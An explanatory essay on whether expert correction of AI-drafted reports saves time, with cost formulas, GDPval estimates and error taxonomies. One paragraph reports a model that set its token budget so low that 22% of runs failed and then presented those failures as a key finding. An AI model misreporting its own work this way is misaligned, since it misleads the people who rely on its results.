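# When experts must correct AI analysis: whether it helps them, how to measure it, and how to arrange the work

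## What it means for an expert to correct a model's analysis

Language models can write a report, diagnosis, legal memo or piece of software that looks finished within minutes. A doctor, lawyer, engineer or scientist who is still responsible for the work then checks the output and corrects the errors they find. This is meant to save the expert time, and it often does. But correcting the output can take longer than doing the whole job without the model, and the expert can end up signing something worse than they would have written alone.

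In an invented example, a drainage engineer at a county road authority has to report how wide a pipe must be to carry a stream under a new road. Writing the report herself would take a day. This time she has a model write a first draft, which takes a few minutes and runs to eight pages, with rainfall statistics, a peak flow, a pipe diameter and a cost estimate.

The peak flow comes from a standard formula for small catchments, Q = C × i × A / 360. Here Q is the flow in cubic metres per second, i the intensity of the design storm in millimetres per hour, A the area in hectares, and C the share of the rain that runs off instead of soaking in. The report uses 60 hectares, 60 millimetres per hour and a C of 0.3, reasonable for farmland, to get 3 cubic metres per second. The arithmetic is right, but a retail park now covers half the land. With that much roof and asphalt, C is closer to 0.6, which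 doubles the flow.

She reads the eight pages, sees the wrong year for the site survey and corrects it in five seconds. Nothing else looks odd, so she has to decide what to check. She recomputes the formula, and it holds. She spends forty minutes comparing the rainfall table with the gauge records, and they match. She could look up the runoff value for farmland in a handbook, and that would match too. The check that matters is a glance at a recent aerial photograph, but nothing in the report points to it. Suppose she looks at the photograph anyway, because she once sat in traffic outside that retail park.

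Then she has to choose between repairing the analysis and discarding it. Repairing it takes more than changing 0.3 to 0.6. Water runs off asphalt faster than off a field, so a shorter, more intense storm now produces the peak flow, and she has to change the rainfall figure as well. Then she has to revise the pipe, the embankment and the cost. She might do better to keep only the rainfall table and start again with a method that suits a half-built-up catchment. Either way, she has already spent over an hour and still has most of the day's work to do.

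### The terms

From here on, a *draft* is any model output that goes to an expert who remains responsible for the final version. *Checking* means finding out whether the draft is right. *Correction* means changing or redoing the draft after finding a fault. The forty minutes spent on the rainfall table were checking, and they led to no correction. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) point out that in research, reading the sources or reproducing a result takes time even when the model's contribution is sound.

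The wrong survey year is a *local error*, a fault she can fix without touching the rest of the draft. The runoff value is a *fundamental error*, a fault in the question, method, assumption or framing, so she must redo whatever depends on it. The length of the edit doesn't reliably show which kind she has found, since changing the runoff value from 0.3 to 0.6 alters only one digit. Celik and Al-Hashimi observe that a brief answer can introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. They argue that when such an assumption proves wrong, every claim that depends on it must be reviewed again.

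Real drafts contain faults like this. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one from the research group Epoch AI, which gave leading models tasks from its own daily work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the token budget (the cap on how much text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who took over that draft would have to run the failed tests again and reconsider the finding, because editing the sentence would not fix it.

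The last term is the *unaided baseline*, which is how long the expert would take to do the same work without the model and how good that work would be. For the engineer, it is a day and how often her own reports turn out to be right. This baseline is harder to measure than the other terms because nobody can do the same report twice with a fresh mind, so in practice someone has to estimate it from other reports or other engineers.

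### Three comparisons

Did the draft help her? People who ask this may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

One question is whether the expert finishes faster with the model than without it. The assisted time runs from receiving the task to handing over the result, and includes reading, waiting, checking and repair. (The break-even point, the checking time at which assisted and unaided work take equally long, needs its own calculation.) But an expert can also be faster by skipping the checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts using the same model to write the same one-page brief of company figures, which takes ninety minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The second reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six, leaving both errors in.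 Lijo argues that the second analyst has only shifted twenty-eight minutes of work to whoever finds the mistakes.

So whether the final version is better than what the expert would have produced alone is a separate question. To answer it, someone independent has to look for faults in both kinds of work without knowing which is which. Lijo proposes measuring the difference between the chance of a fault in the assisted version and the chance in the unaided one. Experts can save time with a model and still be more likely to leave a fault. Lijo cites an experiment that gave consultants a task the researchers had picked to lie just outside what the model did well. Those with the model were faster but 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

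People ask much less often whether the expert's corrections improve the model's draft. Suppose that out of a hundred culvert reports, an engineer gets 88 right on her own, the model gets 94 right, and the engineer correcting the model's drafts gets 91 right. The drafts helped her, but her corrections made them worse overall, perhaps because she fixed two wrong reports and introduced errors into five correct ones. A manager who compares her result only with her unaided work will miss that harm. Comparing it only with the model's result might lead the manager to take her off the job, which could also be a mistake if the two errors she fixed would have led to a road washing away.

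As early as 1985, David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, argued in *Cognitive Technologies* that a human and a machine together should do better than either could alone. He was writing about the expert systems of the time, programs that asked a user for data and returned a diagnosis or plan. Woods thought designers should judge these systems by how well the human and machine did together, not by whether the machine was usually correct. He also warned that a poorly designed combination may do worse than the machine by itself.

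### Why checking is a different job

The culvert case suggests that checking an analysis is a different task from doing it, not a lighter version of it. Had the engineer written the report herself, she would have had to ask what covers the land in order to choose a runoff value, and she would have come across the aerial photograph in the process. The draft already contained a sensible-looking value, so she had to think of the question herself.

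*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), an essay on handing research tasks to AI, makes the same argument about code. Someone who reviews another author's 200-line script has to reconstruct the logic before judging it, whereas someone who writes the script learns the logic along the way. The essay even claims that the review takes more focused effort than the writing. That seems too strong as a general rule, since plenty of scripts are quick to test. It is harder to dispute the essay's other example, that judging whether a statistical analysis suits the data takes the same statistical knowledge as choosing the analysis.

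*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) lists what the reconstruction involves for a scientific paper. A reader has to identify the main claims, locate the evidence for each, recover the assumptions, check whether the evidence supports the claims, judge whether the method fits the question, and keep track of the limitations. Ordinary prose makes this hard, because authors leave out assumptions that would be tedious to list and use "therefore" to mark connections they could have drawn as a diagram. A reader can at least suppose that a human author had a worked-out argument behind the text, but Ma worries that a model may produce the text without one.

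In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the effort this takes the verification burden. Part of the burden is that checking has no clear stopping point. Someone making a thing generally knows when it is done, or at least good enough, but someone checking a draft can't tell in advance whether it contains an error, where it might be, or what kind. The engineer could have stopped after the arithmetic or after the rainfall table without any sign that she was stopping too soon. If she does find an error, she has to check the correction too. If she finds nothing, she has worked for an hour with nothing to show for it, which Feigh counts as a burden on motivation.

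A tool could make this easier by showing which parts are doubtful, but many don't. *The Checking Problem*, a 2026 analysis of what regulated firms need before they deploy AI, found that without a confidence signal from the tool, the reviewer has no basis for leaving any of its output unchecked.

Experts spend some of their time just getting the evidence they need to judge a model's analysis. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026) watched ten scientists use Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic, on their own images of tissue. One doctoral researcher had asked it to remove background signal from an image. The agent returned the image but kept running, and the researcher could not tell what it was doing. The researcher decided to stop it, asked it to explain a piece of notation, looked through files and logs, and finally opened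 the data in napari, a familiar image viewer. There, a trained eye could see that the background had been removed correctly. The result had been right from the start, and all of the researcher's work after the agent returned it was checking.

Four of the ten went to napari in this way. Another of these four wanted to check whether the software had drawn the cell boundaries correctly. This scientist got still pictures of suspect cells but needed to see the actual tissue, and was back in napari within minutes. Hugie and colleagues did not measure how often the scientists' verdicts were right, and they caution that verification in their sense does not necessarily establish that a result is correct. A study of ten people using a newly released product can't show how common this is, but it does show that an expert may know exactly which check to make and still have to work to carry it out.

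### Who decides and who answers for it

When the engineer signs the report, the road authority will hold her responsible for the pipe, even though the model chose the method, the runoff value and the order of the argument. She can overrule any of these choices in principle, but Woods doubted that such authority means much in practice. If a system presents a finished solution, the user's only real options are to accept or reject it. Woods expected some people to always find a reason to reject the machine's answer, and others to stop overruling it whatever the circumstances because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Going along with a machine against one's own judgement is now called automation bias. Woods called the user's position the responsibility-authority double bind and contrasted it with a doctor's referral of a patient to a specialist, which generally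 transfers authority and responsibility together.

Woods also quoted a complaint from 1984 that describes much the same problem as the culvert repair. It was about programs that lay out integrated circuits. Such a program tries to do the whole job without the engineer, then stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer is supposed to finish the layout but doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so has to rethink the entire problem from the beginning.

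Current models ease this bind in one respect, because an expert can ask for reasons, request another method or have one part redone instead of simply accepting or rejecting the analysis. How much this helps depends on whether the expert can see what the model is doing, and eight of the ten scientists whom Hugie and colleagues observed had trouble following the agent's work as it ran. Being able to question the model also doesn't relieve time pressure. If a manager has planned on a report taking two hours, an engineer who overrules the draft has to explain why it took all day. Feigh concludes that organisations that keep workers accountable must also give them the time, training and authority to check.

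### Stronger models, fewer faults

Expert correction would matter much less if models' drafts were about to stop containing errors, and models have become very good. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Anthropic's newest model to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. OpenAI has published a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and Celik and Al-Hashimi describe the result as the product of a largely autonomous search by AI agents. The record on routine professional work is more mixed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including those two, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

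The errors have also changed. Mollick writes that the weak spots are harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes or invented facts. They are presumably harder to look for, too. The engineer would notice a pipe diameter of forty metres at once, but a farmland coefficient looks normal even if the land is no longer farmland. A similar problem remains even when a computer checks a proof. Celik and Al-Hashimi point out that the computer can check the proof against the statement in its code, but someone still has to judge whether that statement is the problem mathematicians meant.

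In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker who knows the true error rate and weighs checking time against the harm of a missed fault spends less time checking drafts from a better AI model. But the share of faulty work that gets through stays the same until drafts are so good that checking is no longer worth the time, because the worker checks less as the drafts improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, argues that checking can instead take more effort as accuracy improves, because human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often.

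The disagreement depends on one assumption in Lijo's model, that a fault takes the same time to find, on average, however rare such faults have become. That assumption fails if experts get worse at spotting errors they seldom meet, or if the errors that remain are the well-hidden ones, and the more pessimistic view then becomes more plausible. Both works rely on theory here, and neither tests the assumption on experts correcting drafts.

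Some tasks no longer need much expert correction. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from its tests because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Hong and colleagues say the group now partly automates that step. Where a missed fault would do more harm than a bad chart, someone must first establish that the drafts are good enough to use unchecked. In Lijo's worked example, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are faulty. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an organisation would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind in a row and find no faults.

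## Estimating whether correcting a draft can beat starting from scratch

Whether a draft saves an expert time depends mainly on how often drafts are right, how long they take to check, and how much work remains when one is wrong. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) combines these quantities in a small mathematical model. In the model, a worker can do a task alone, pass on an AI's output unread, or check the output and redo the task if it looks wrong.

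### Two formulas

Suppose the drainage engineer also writes short condition reports on culverts under farm tracks. Each takes her an hour, and 95% of them are right. A model can now draft these reports. She spends fifteen minutes checking each draft and notices nine out of ten faulty ones.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| C_w | time she needs to do the task alone | 60 minutes |
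| p_w | chance that her own work is right | 95% |
| C_a | cost of producing the draft | 0 |
| p_a | chance that the draft is right | 70% or 20% |
| s | effort she puts into checking, from 0 to 1 | held fixed |
| C_v(s) | time that this checking takes | 15 minutes |
| φ(s) | chance that she notices a wrong draft is wrong | 90% |
| d | share of the tasks she hands to the model | 1 |

If she hands over every report, her expected time for each is

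time = C_a + C_v + (1 − p_a) × φ × C_w

She always spends the fifteen minutes, and she spends another hour whenever the draft is wrong and she notices. The matching formula for quality is

success = p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w

because the final report can be right in two ways. Either the draft was sound from the start, or she caught the fault and then got her own version right. If she hands over only some of the reports, each formula becomes a weighted average with her unaided figure.

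With a model that is right 70% of the time, she needs 15 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 31.2 minutes per report, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 95.7%, of the reports are right. This nearly halves her time without lowering quality. With a model that is right only 20% of the time, she needs 58.2 minutes, and 88.4% of the reports are right. She saves less than two minutes per report and sends out more than twice as many faulty ones as before.

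Setting the assisted time equal to the unaided time gives the break-even point for checking:

C_v = C_w × [1 − (1 − p_a) × φ]

This comes to 43.8 minutes for the better model and 16.8 for the worse one. She could take almost three times as long over each check and still gain from the better model's drafts, but one phone call during a check would cancel the gain from the worse model's drafts.

The time formula makes a worse checker look faster, because she redoes fewer drafts. If the engineer noticed only half the faulty drafts from the 20% model, her average time would fall to 39 minutes and her break-even point would rise to 36 minutes, but 42% of her reports would be wrong.

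She could improve quality by checking harder, but that takes more time. To get back to 95% with the 20% model, she would have to notice 98.7% of the faulty drafts. One curve that Huang and colleagues use for detection is φ = 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's reliability as a checker and s is her effort, so she catches less with each extra minute. If time is proportional to effort, she needs about 28 minutes of checking to reach 98.7%, which raises her total to 76 minutes. With drafts that poor, she can match either the speed or the quality of her unaided work, but not both.

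### Why small differences flip the choice

The worker in the model chooses whichever option is worth most to her. Huang and colleagues write this as

U = b × p − ℓ × (1 − p) − cost

where p is the chance of success, b is what she gains from a right result and ℓ is what she loses from a wrong one. Only the sum b + ℓ affects the choice. Suppose that a right report instead of a wrong one is worth 300 minutes of her time, and that she has the 70% model. Leaving out the constant ℓ, working alone scores 0.95 × 300 − 60 = 225, and passing drafts on unread scores 0.7 × 300 = 210.

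The score for checked drafts rises from just under 225 if she notices 44% of the faulty ones to just over 225 if she notices 45%. That small difference is enough to switch her from writing every report herself to checking drafts for all of them. She has no reason to hand over only a tenth of the reports, because each one she hands over adds the same small gain or loss. When she switches, her time falls from 60 minutes to 23 and the share of correct reports drops from 95% to 83%.

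That is good for her but may be very bad for the road authority. Suppose a correct report is worth 600 minutes to the authority, which also pays for her time. The authority then loses the equivalent of 36 minutes on every report she now handles this way, and it would gain from the drafts only if she noticed at least 69% of the faulty ones. If she notices between 44% and 69%, her best choice harms the authority. This happens even though she is acting rationally, without laziness or misplaced trust in the machine, because the authority has more to lose from a wrong report than she does.

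Huang and colleagues prove this pattern for a general class of checking and cost curves. The worker's best option is to work alone, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking, depending on how well she checks and how fast she does the task herself. The boundaries between the three options are sharp. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows faster than the share of work delegated, the best option changes gradually instead, but the conflict with the employer remains.

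A better model can also make the results worse. A colleague who would notice only a quarter of the faulty drafts, and who also values a right report at 300 minutes, does best working alone if the model is right 74% of the time. If the model is right 76% of the time, the colleague does best passing the drafts on unread, so the two-point improvement cuts the share of right reports from 95% to 76%. Huang and colleagues find the same danger when workers overestimate the model and when they have too little time to do the task themselves.

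An employer who can see how much checking workers do can pay for it directly. In Huang and colleagues' simulations, such pay widens the range of workers who check their drafts and shrinks the range in which the employer loses. A fixed bonus for right results helps with some workers but costs more than it brings in with others.

### Rejected drafts, hard cases and partial reuse

The formulas assume that the expert never rejects a sound draft. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects one in ten of the sound drafts from the 70% model. If she redoes them as well as her other reports, she loses about four minutes on average and almost no accuracy. But an expert who disagrees with a right answer may well be mistaken about that case. If half of the rejected sound drafts end up wrong, her success rate falls to about 92%, which is lower than when she works alone.

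Huang and colleagues found such rejections when they applied the model to radiologists reading chest X-rays. In 4.9% of cases, the clinician appeared to have overridden an AI answer that matched the expert reference. They treated these cases as errors and excluded them because the model doesn't allow for them. In their worked example of one clinician, 38 cases remained. The clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with the AI got 15. These differences are tiny, and the data leave out one way that assistance can do harm.

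The time figures need even more caution. Huang and colleagues put the assisted reading at 116.8 seconds, against 172.5 without the AI, but the recorded time with the AI was longer than the time without it. They got the lower number by treating much of the recorded time as data entry, and for every case where the clinician kept the AI's answer, they subtracted the full average time of an unaided reading. They present the exercise as a way of mapping data onto the model, not as a test of the model, and it can't show that the AI saved the clinician any time.

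The formula for success also uses the engineer's usual 95% success rate for the reports she redoes. But the reports a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. If she is right on only 85% of those, her assisted success rate with the 70% model is 93%, even though her overall unaided rate is still 95%. Experts' success rate on the tasks where the model fails is therefore a better guide to whether a draft will help than their average success rate.

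The assumption that she redoes a faulty draft from scratch works against the draft. She could often keep the survey data and the layout. Huang and colleagues allow for this with a factor κ, the share of the full work that a correction takes:

time = C_a + C_v + (1 − p_a) × φ × κ × C_w

If a correction takes half as long as a fresh start, the engineer's time with the 20% model drops from 58.2 minutes to 36.6. With the 70% model it drops from 31.2 to 23.1, a smaller gain because she has fewer drafts to correct. Huang and colleagues tried κ = 0.8 in their simulation, where a correction takes 80% as long as a fresh start, and found almost no change in which option workers should choose. The same value would raise the engineer's saving with the 20% model from under two minutes to about ten, so their result probably reflects the numbers they picked more than the effect of reuse in general.

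The extended formula keeps κ between 0 and 1, but repairing a fundamental error like the one in the retail park report can take longer than starting again. With the 20% model, the whole saving disappears once a correction takes 4% longer than a fresh report. Reusing part of a draft may also carry over faults that a fresh start would have avoided, but the formula leaves the success rate unchanged.

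### Where the numbers come from

Huang and colleagues take the quality of the draft and the effort of checking it as given. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) tries to explain what determines them. It treats a task as a series of E small decisions and divides human effort into specifying what the model should do, checking its output, correcting its errors, and breaking the task into pieces the model can handle. Specifying the task and breaking it up belong in C_a, which was zero in the engineer's example. If she spends ten minutes briefing the model on each culvert, using the 20% model takes her more time than it saves.

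Two properties of the task then decide how much effort each decision takes. Novelty, written ν, is the fraction of decisions that the model can't predict from what it already knows, and verifiability, written v, is how far a computer can check the output automatically. Routine work with an automatic test, such as fixing a simple bug, needs little from a person. A routine report without such a test still needs a reader. Liang's hardest case is new work that no computer can check, such as a product strategy, where someone has to both specify and verify. One of Liang's formulas puts effort per decision at

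ν × (1 − 0.8v) + 0.05 × (1 − v) + 0.02

This gives 0.05 for a task with 10% novelty and 90% verifiability, and 0.80, about fifteen times as much, for one with 80% novelty and 10% verifiability. Liang chose the constants for illustration, so the ranking is more informative than the ratio.

In Liang's simulations, a person using a fairly unreliable model on a task with 30% novelty spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of telling the model what to do in a single novel decision. Correction accounts for 0.49 of that, specification for 0.30 and checking for only 0.05. With a more accurate model that catches most of its own errors, the total falls to 0.36, most of it for specification. With the unreliable model and 80% novelty, the total rises to 1.99. Liang offers this as an explanation for a trial in which software developers worked more slowly with AI than without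 it.

Longer drafts are more likely to contain an error, because each step is another chance to make one. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person would have to check the work every 22 steps at 99% accuracy and every four steps at 95%. An estimate of p_a from two-page memos will therefore be too high for a forty-page report.

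Liang's main conclusion is that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task unless the model can do all of it, and that better models lower the effort per decision without changing this. Liang admits that most of this result follows from assuming a fixed effort per decision. Liang thinks the prediction most likely to be wrong is that people will need either proportional effort or almost no effort, with nothing in between. It would fail if one instruction settled many later decisions, or if the model learned what the person wanted as it worked. The largely autonomous search behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result already fits badly with Liang's claim that novel work needs detailed human specification even where a computer can check the answer. Liang's account is more convincing for a culvert report, where no computer can confirm that the runoff value suits the land.

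### GDPval's calculation

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of estimate for real professional work. It collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and financial analysts. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own jobs, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation were given the request and reference files, and ranked two or more results without being told which came from a person. They took over an hour per comparison. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits of style. Two human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

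The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of the tasks. To turn such results into time, Patwardhan and colleagues imagine an expert who asks the model for a result, reviews it, and asks again if it isn't good enough. After n failed attempts the expert does the task alone. The expected time is

(M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R the time a review takes, H the time a human takes to do the task, and w the model's win rate, which stands in for the chance that a result is good enough. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109 minutes. With n = 1, the formula reduces to M + R + (1 − w) × H, which is Huang and colleagues' time formula for a checker who never misses a bad draft.

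| Model | Win rate | Speed, one try | Cost, one try | Speed, unlimited tries | Cost, unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

A figure above 1 means the expert with the model is faster or cheaper than the expert alone. Patwardhan and colleagues label the last two columns "try n times", but the numbers match the formula only if n is infinite, meaning the expert never stops asking the model. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person without review, but trying it once and reviewing the result saves about 44 minutes out of 404.

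The break-even win rate for a single try is (M + R) / H, which is about 28% for GPT-5. A second or third try is worthwhile only if the win rate exceeds the same threshold, which is why GPT-4o looks so much worse when the expert keeps trying.

The columns for unlimited tries are probably too optimistic, because they apply the average win rate to every attempt, even after the model has failed the same task. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds 78% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 39%, and the result for one try stays the same. But an expert who allows three tries would now average 446 minutes, which is longer than doing everything alone, instead of the 317 minutes given by the formula with a uniform 39%. Patwardhan and colleagues point to an effect in the other direction, since a real user would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at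 reviewing. Which effect is larger depends on how often a retry succeeds on a task the model has already failed, which a team can count from its own records.

### What the savings leave out

A result that loses to a human expert's can still be usable, so assuming that every loss means a complete redo underestimates the model's usefulness. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look at GPT-5's losses, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's version was better, and in about 29% they rated it bad or catastrophic. If an expert had to redo only the bad or catastrophic results, the average time with GPT-5 would be about 185 minutes instead of 360.

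Undetected errors, however, would reduce the estimated saving. Roughly 3% of the ratings for GPT-5's losses were catastrophic, meaning that real use would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a wrong diagnosis. That amounts to at most about one in 55 of all its drafts. The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches all of these errors and leaves out the harm from any that are missed, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. As a rough guide, if reviewers missed half of them and each did damage equal to 80 hours of work, the damage would cancel GPT-5's 44-minute saving. A fair comparison would subtract the catastrophic mistakes that human experts make, but the calculation assumes that the human version is always acceptable.

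The review time of 109 minutes is also a problem, because it comes from graders who were ranking a model's result against other work, usually including a human expert's version of the same task. An expert at work has only the draft, so faults that stand out in a comparison may be harder to see. On the other hand, the calculation counts review time only for the model, although organisations often review human work too.

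GDPval also leaves out most of what Liang calls specification. Its requests give the model all the context it needs at once, whereas at work someone first has to figure out what the task is and where the relevant files are. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The expert can either supply that context, which takes time, or accept a lower chance of a good draft.

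### Newer models and harder tasks

Models have improved a lot since the original calculation. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' later conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, the top model matched or beat the experts in about 74% of comparisons. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Is Here* reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Epoch AI's description of the benchmark notes that the public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate that also counts ties, and the 84.9% is presumably the second kind. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same as each other on its own variant of the test.

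Suppose the times for the task, the review and the model's run have stayed the same, and a tie counts as good enough. One try then takes about 219 minutes at a 74% success rate and 175 minutes at 84.9%, so the expert works 1.8 and 2.3 times as fast, respectively, as without the model. A model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing the result would still take 109 minutes. At 74% and 84.9%, review takes up most of the remaining time, so a quicker way to check would now save more time than a better draft.

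It is less clear whether GDPval scores predict what happens in real offices. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business use of its strongest models grew faster in the kinds of work where GDPval scores had risen more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, which is weak enough to be chance in such a small sample. Greater use also doesn't show that the models saved anyone time.

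The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice of model. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and materials science, on which the best model scored 12%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead. They argue that GDPval should not have chosen fields by their share of the economy, because the strongest models will be worth paying for in only some of them. A GDPx score isn't a win rate against human experts, so it can't go straight into the formula. But if 12% of drafts were usable and review took the same share of the time as in GDPval, trying the model first would take an expert about 16% longer than doing the work from scratch. Using GDPval's success rate instead, a manager would expect the expert to finish in less than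 half the time.

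## Sorting the errors: small repairs and fundamental faults

Two models that are wrong equally often can take up very different amounts of an expert's time. Suppose the drainage engineer could use either of two models that each get 30% of her one-hour condition reports wrong. As before, she checks each draft for fifteen minutes and notices nine out of ten faulty ones. If the faults are wrong dates and pipe labels that take five minutes to fix, she averages about 16 minutes per report. If they are bad methods that force her to start again, she averages about 31.

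A success rate can't show whether a draft's errors need small repairs or are fundamental faults. Before experts begin to rely on the drafts, someone has to read a sample and sort the errors. Most fall into six classes.

| Fault | How to find it | How much of the draft it spoils | Usually cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Read the draft normally | One sentence, unless the words change how certain or how broad a claim is | Repair |
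| Isolated fact | Compare it with the source | The fact itself and anything calculated from it | Repair |
| Omission | List what the answer must cover before reading it | Sometimes nothing, sometimes the conclusion | Repair, if the conclusion survives the addition |
| Wrong method | Decide which method the case needs, or run a case with a known answer | Every result the method produced, though the inputs may be sound | Fresh start that keeps the inputs |
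| Wrong framing | Write down the question and its purpose before reading | Nearly everything, even if each statement is true | Fresh start |
| Misread results | Go back to the raw output and look for another explanation | The finding and the advice based on it | Repair if the data are sound, otherwise a rerun |

Whether an error needs a small repair or is a fundamental fault depends on how it affects the rest of the draft, which may not be obvious from the error itself. The runoff value in the retail park report looked like an isolated factual error, but it belongs in the same class as using a wrong method.

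### How to sort a sample

The drafts should be picked at random from the real task, including ones nobody has complained about. Thirty may be too few, because a fault that occurs in one draft in twenty has about a 20% chance of not appearing in any of them. With sixty drafts, that chance falls below 5%.

The person who sorts the errors should know the subject well enough to do the task alone. Before opening a draft, they write down the question, what the answer is for, a suitable method and the points the answer has to cover. Otherwise, a missing point or a misunderstood question is easy to overlook, because nothing in the draft looks wrong.

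Then the sorter reads the draft twice, first freely and then with a checklist of possible faults, and records in which reading they found each fault. The second reading can make a large difference. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answers questions about scientific papers, and asked experts to judge its answers about papers they had written. A team that included three of these experts used 68 questions and answers to derive a scheme of 20 error patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center then tested the scheme. Each first commented freely on the answers to twelve of their own questions, then reviewed the answers again using a list of questions based on the scheme.

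All ten experts noticed unprompted that the system had misunderstood something in a paper. Only one noticed false citation details, such as invented authors or page numbers, and that was by chance, because the expert's own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight experts found such details according to the results table, though the text names only five. Some of the gain may come from looking twice, as the checklist always came second. The system also ran on a small, older model, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. But the experts were reading about their own papers, and most still missed false references until a checklist question prompted them to look.

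For each fault, the sorter asks what else would have to change if someone corrected it. One answer in the same research was about "BVI noise". In the study of helicopter rotors, BVI stands for blade vortex interaction, but the system expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem". An expert could have fixed that error alone by replacing three words. But the answer went on to discuss monopole terms, when this kind of noise relates to dipole terms, so the explanation had to be removed too. The sorter should count this as one fault with a consequence, because counting two separate faults would hide that correcting the acronym is not enough.

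Finally, the sorter compares repair with a fresh start. Repair includes fixing the fault, reworking everything that depends on it and checking the new version. A fresh start includes doing the task again with whatever parts of the draft were sound. Time already spent on checking doesn't belong on either side, because it is gone whichever option the expert chooses. (It does count towards the break-even point, which concerns whether to use drafts in the first place.)

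### What clinicians change

Hospitals have a ready supply of corrected drafts, because many clinicians now use tools that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 edited notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties at one health system in California. Software marked 1,804 changes to the wording, and eight coders grouped them into 713 edits, each covering the sentences around a change.

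Most of these edits concerned medical content. Tests, procedures or orders came up in 40.0% of the edits, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%, and one edit could involve several of these. Changes to style were much less common. Clinicians swapped everyday words for medical ones or the reverse in 7.2% of edits, changed abbreviations in 4.5%, and adjusted politeness or empathy in 3.1%.

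These percentages don't show how serious the faults were, because the labels record what each edit was about, not its consequences. Guo and colleagues describe an edit that changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug twice a day to 500 mg twice a day. The error was confined to one fact and quick to fix, but missing it would be dangerous. In another note, a clinician replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of skin and muscle, with a suspected drug reaction because a blood panel was negative. That edit may be just as short, but any treatment plan based on the first diagnosis would need rethinking.

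Many of the edits added missing details. A hand surgeon replaced general remarks about symptoms with measured values and findings for particular fingers, and added which fingers would be operated on. Cardiologists added how much exercise a patient could manage before symptoms began. Every sentence in these drafts may have been true, but the notes were too general for the specialists who had to use them.

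Clinicians changed the certainty of a claim in only 4.1% of the edits, typically from "due to" to "likely due to". These edits can still matter, because the next doctor may keep investigating a cause described as likely but treat one stated without qualification as settled. A change in wording is minor only if a reader would act the same way on either version.

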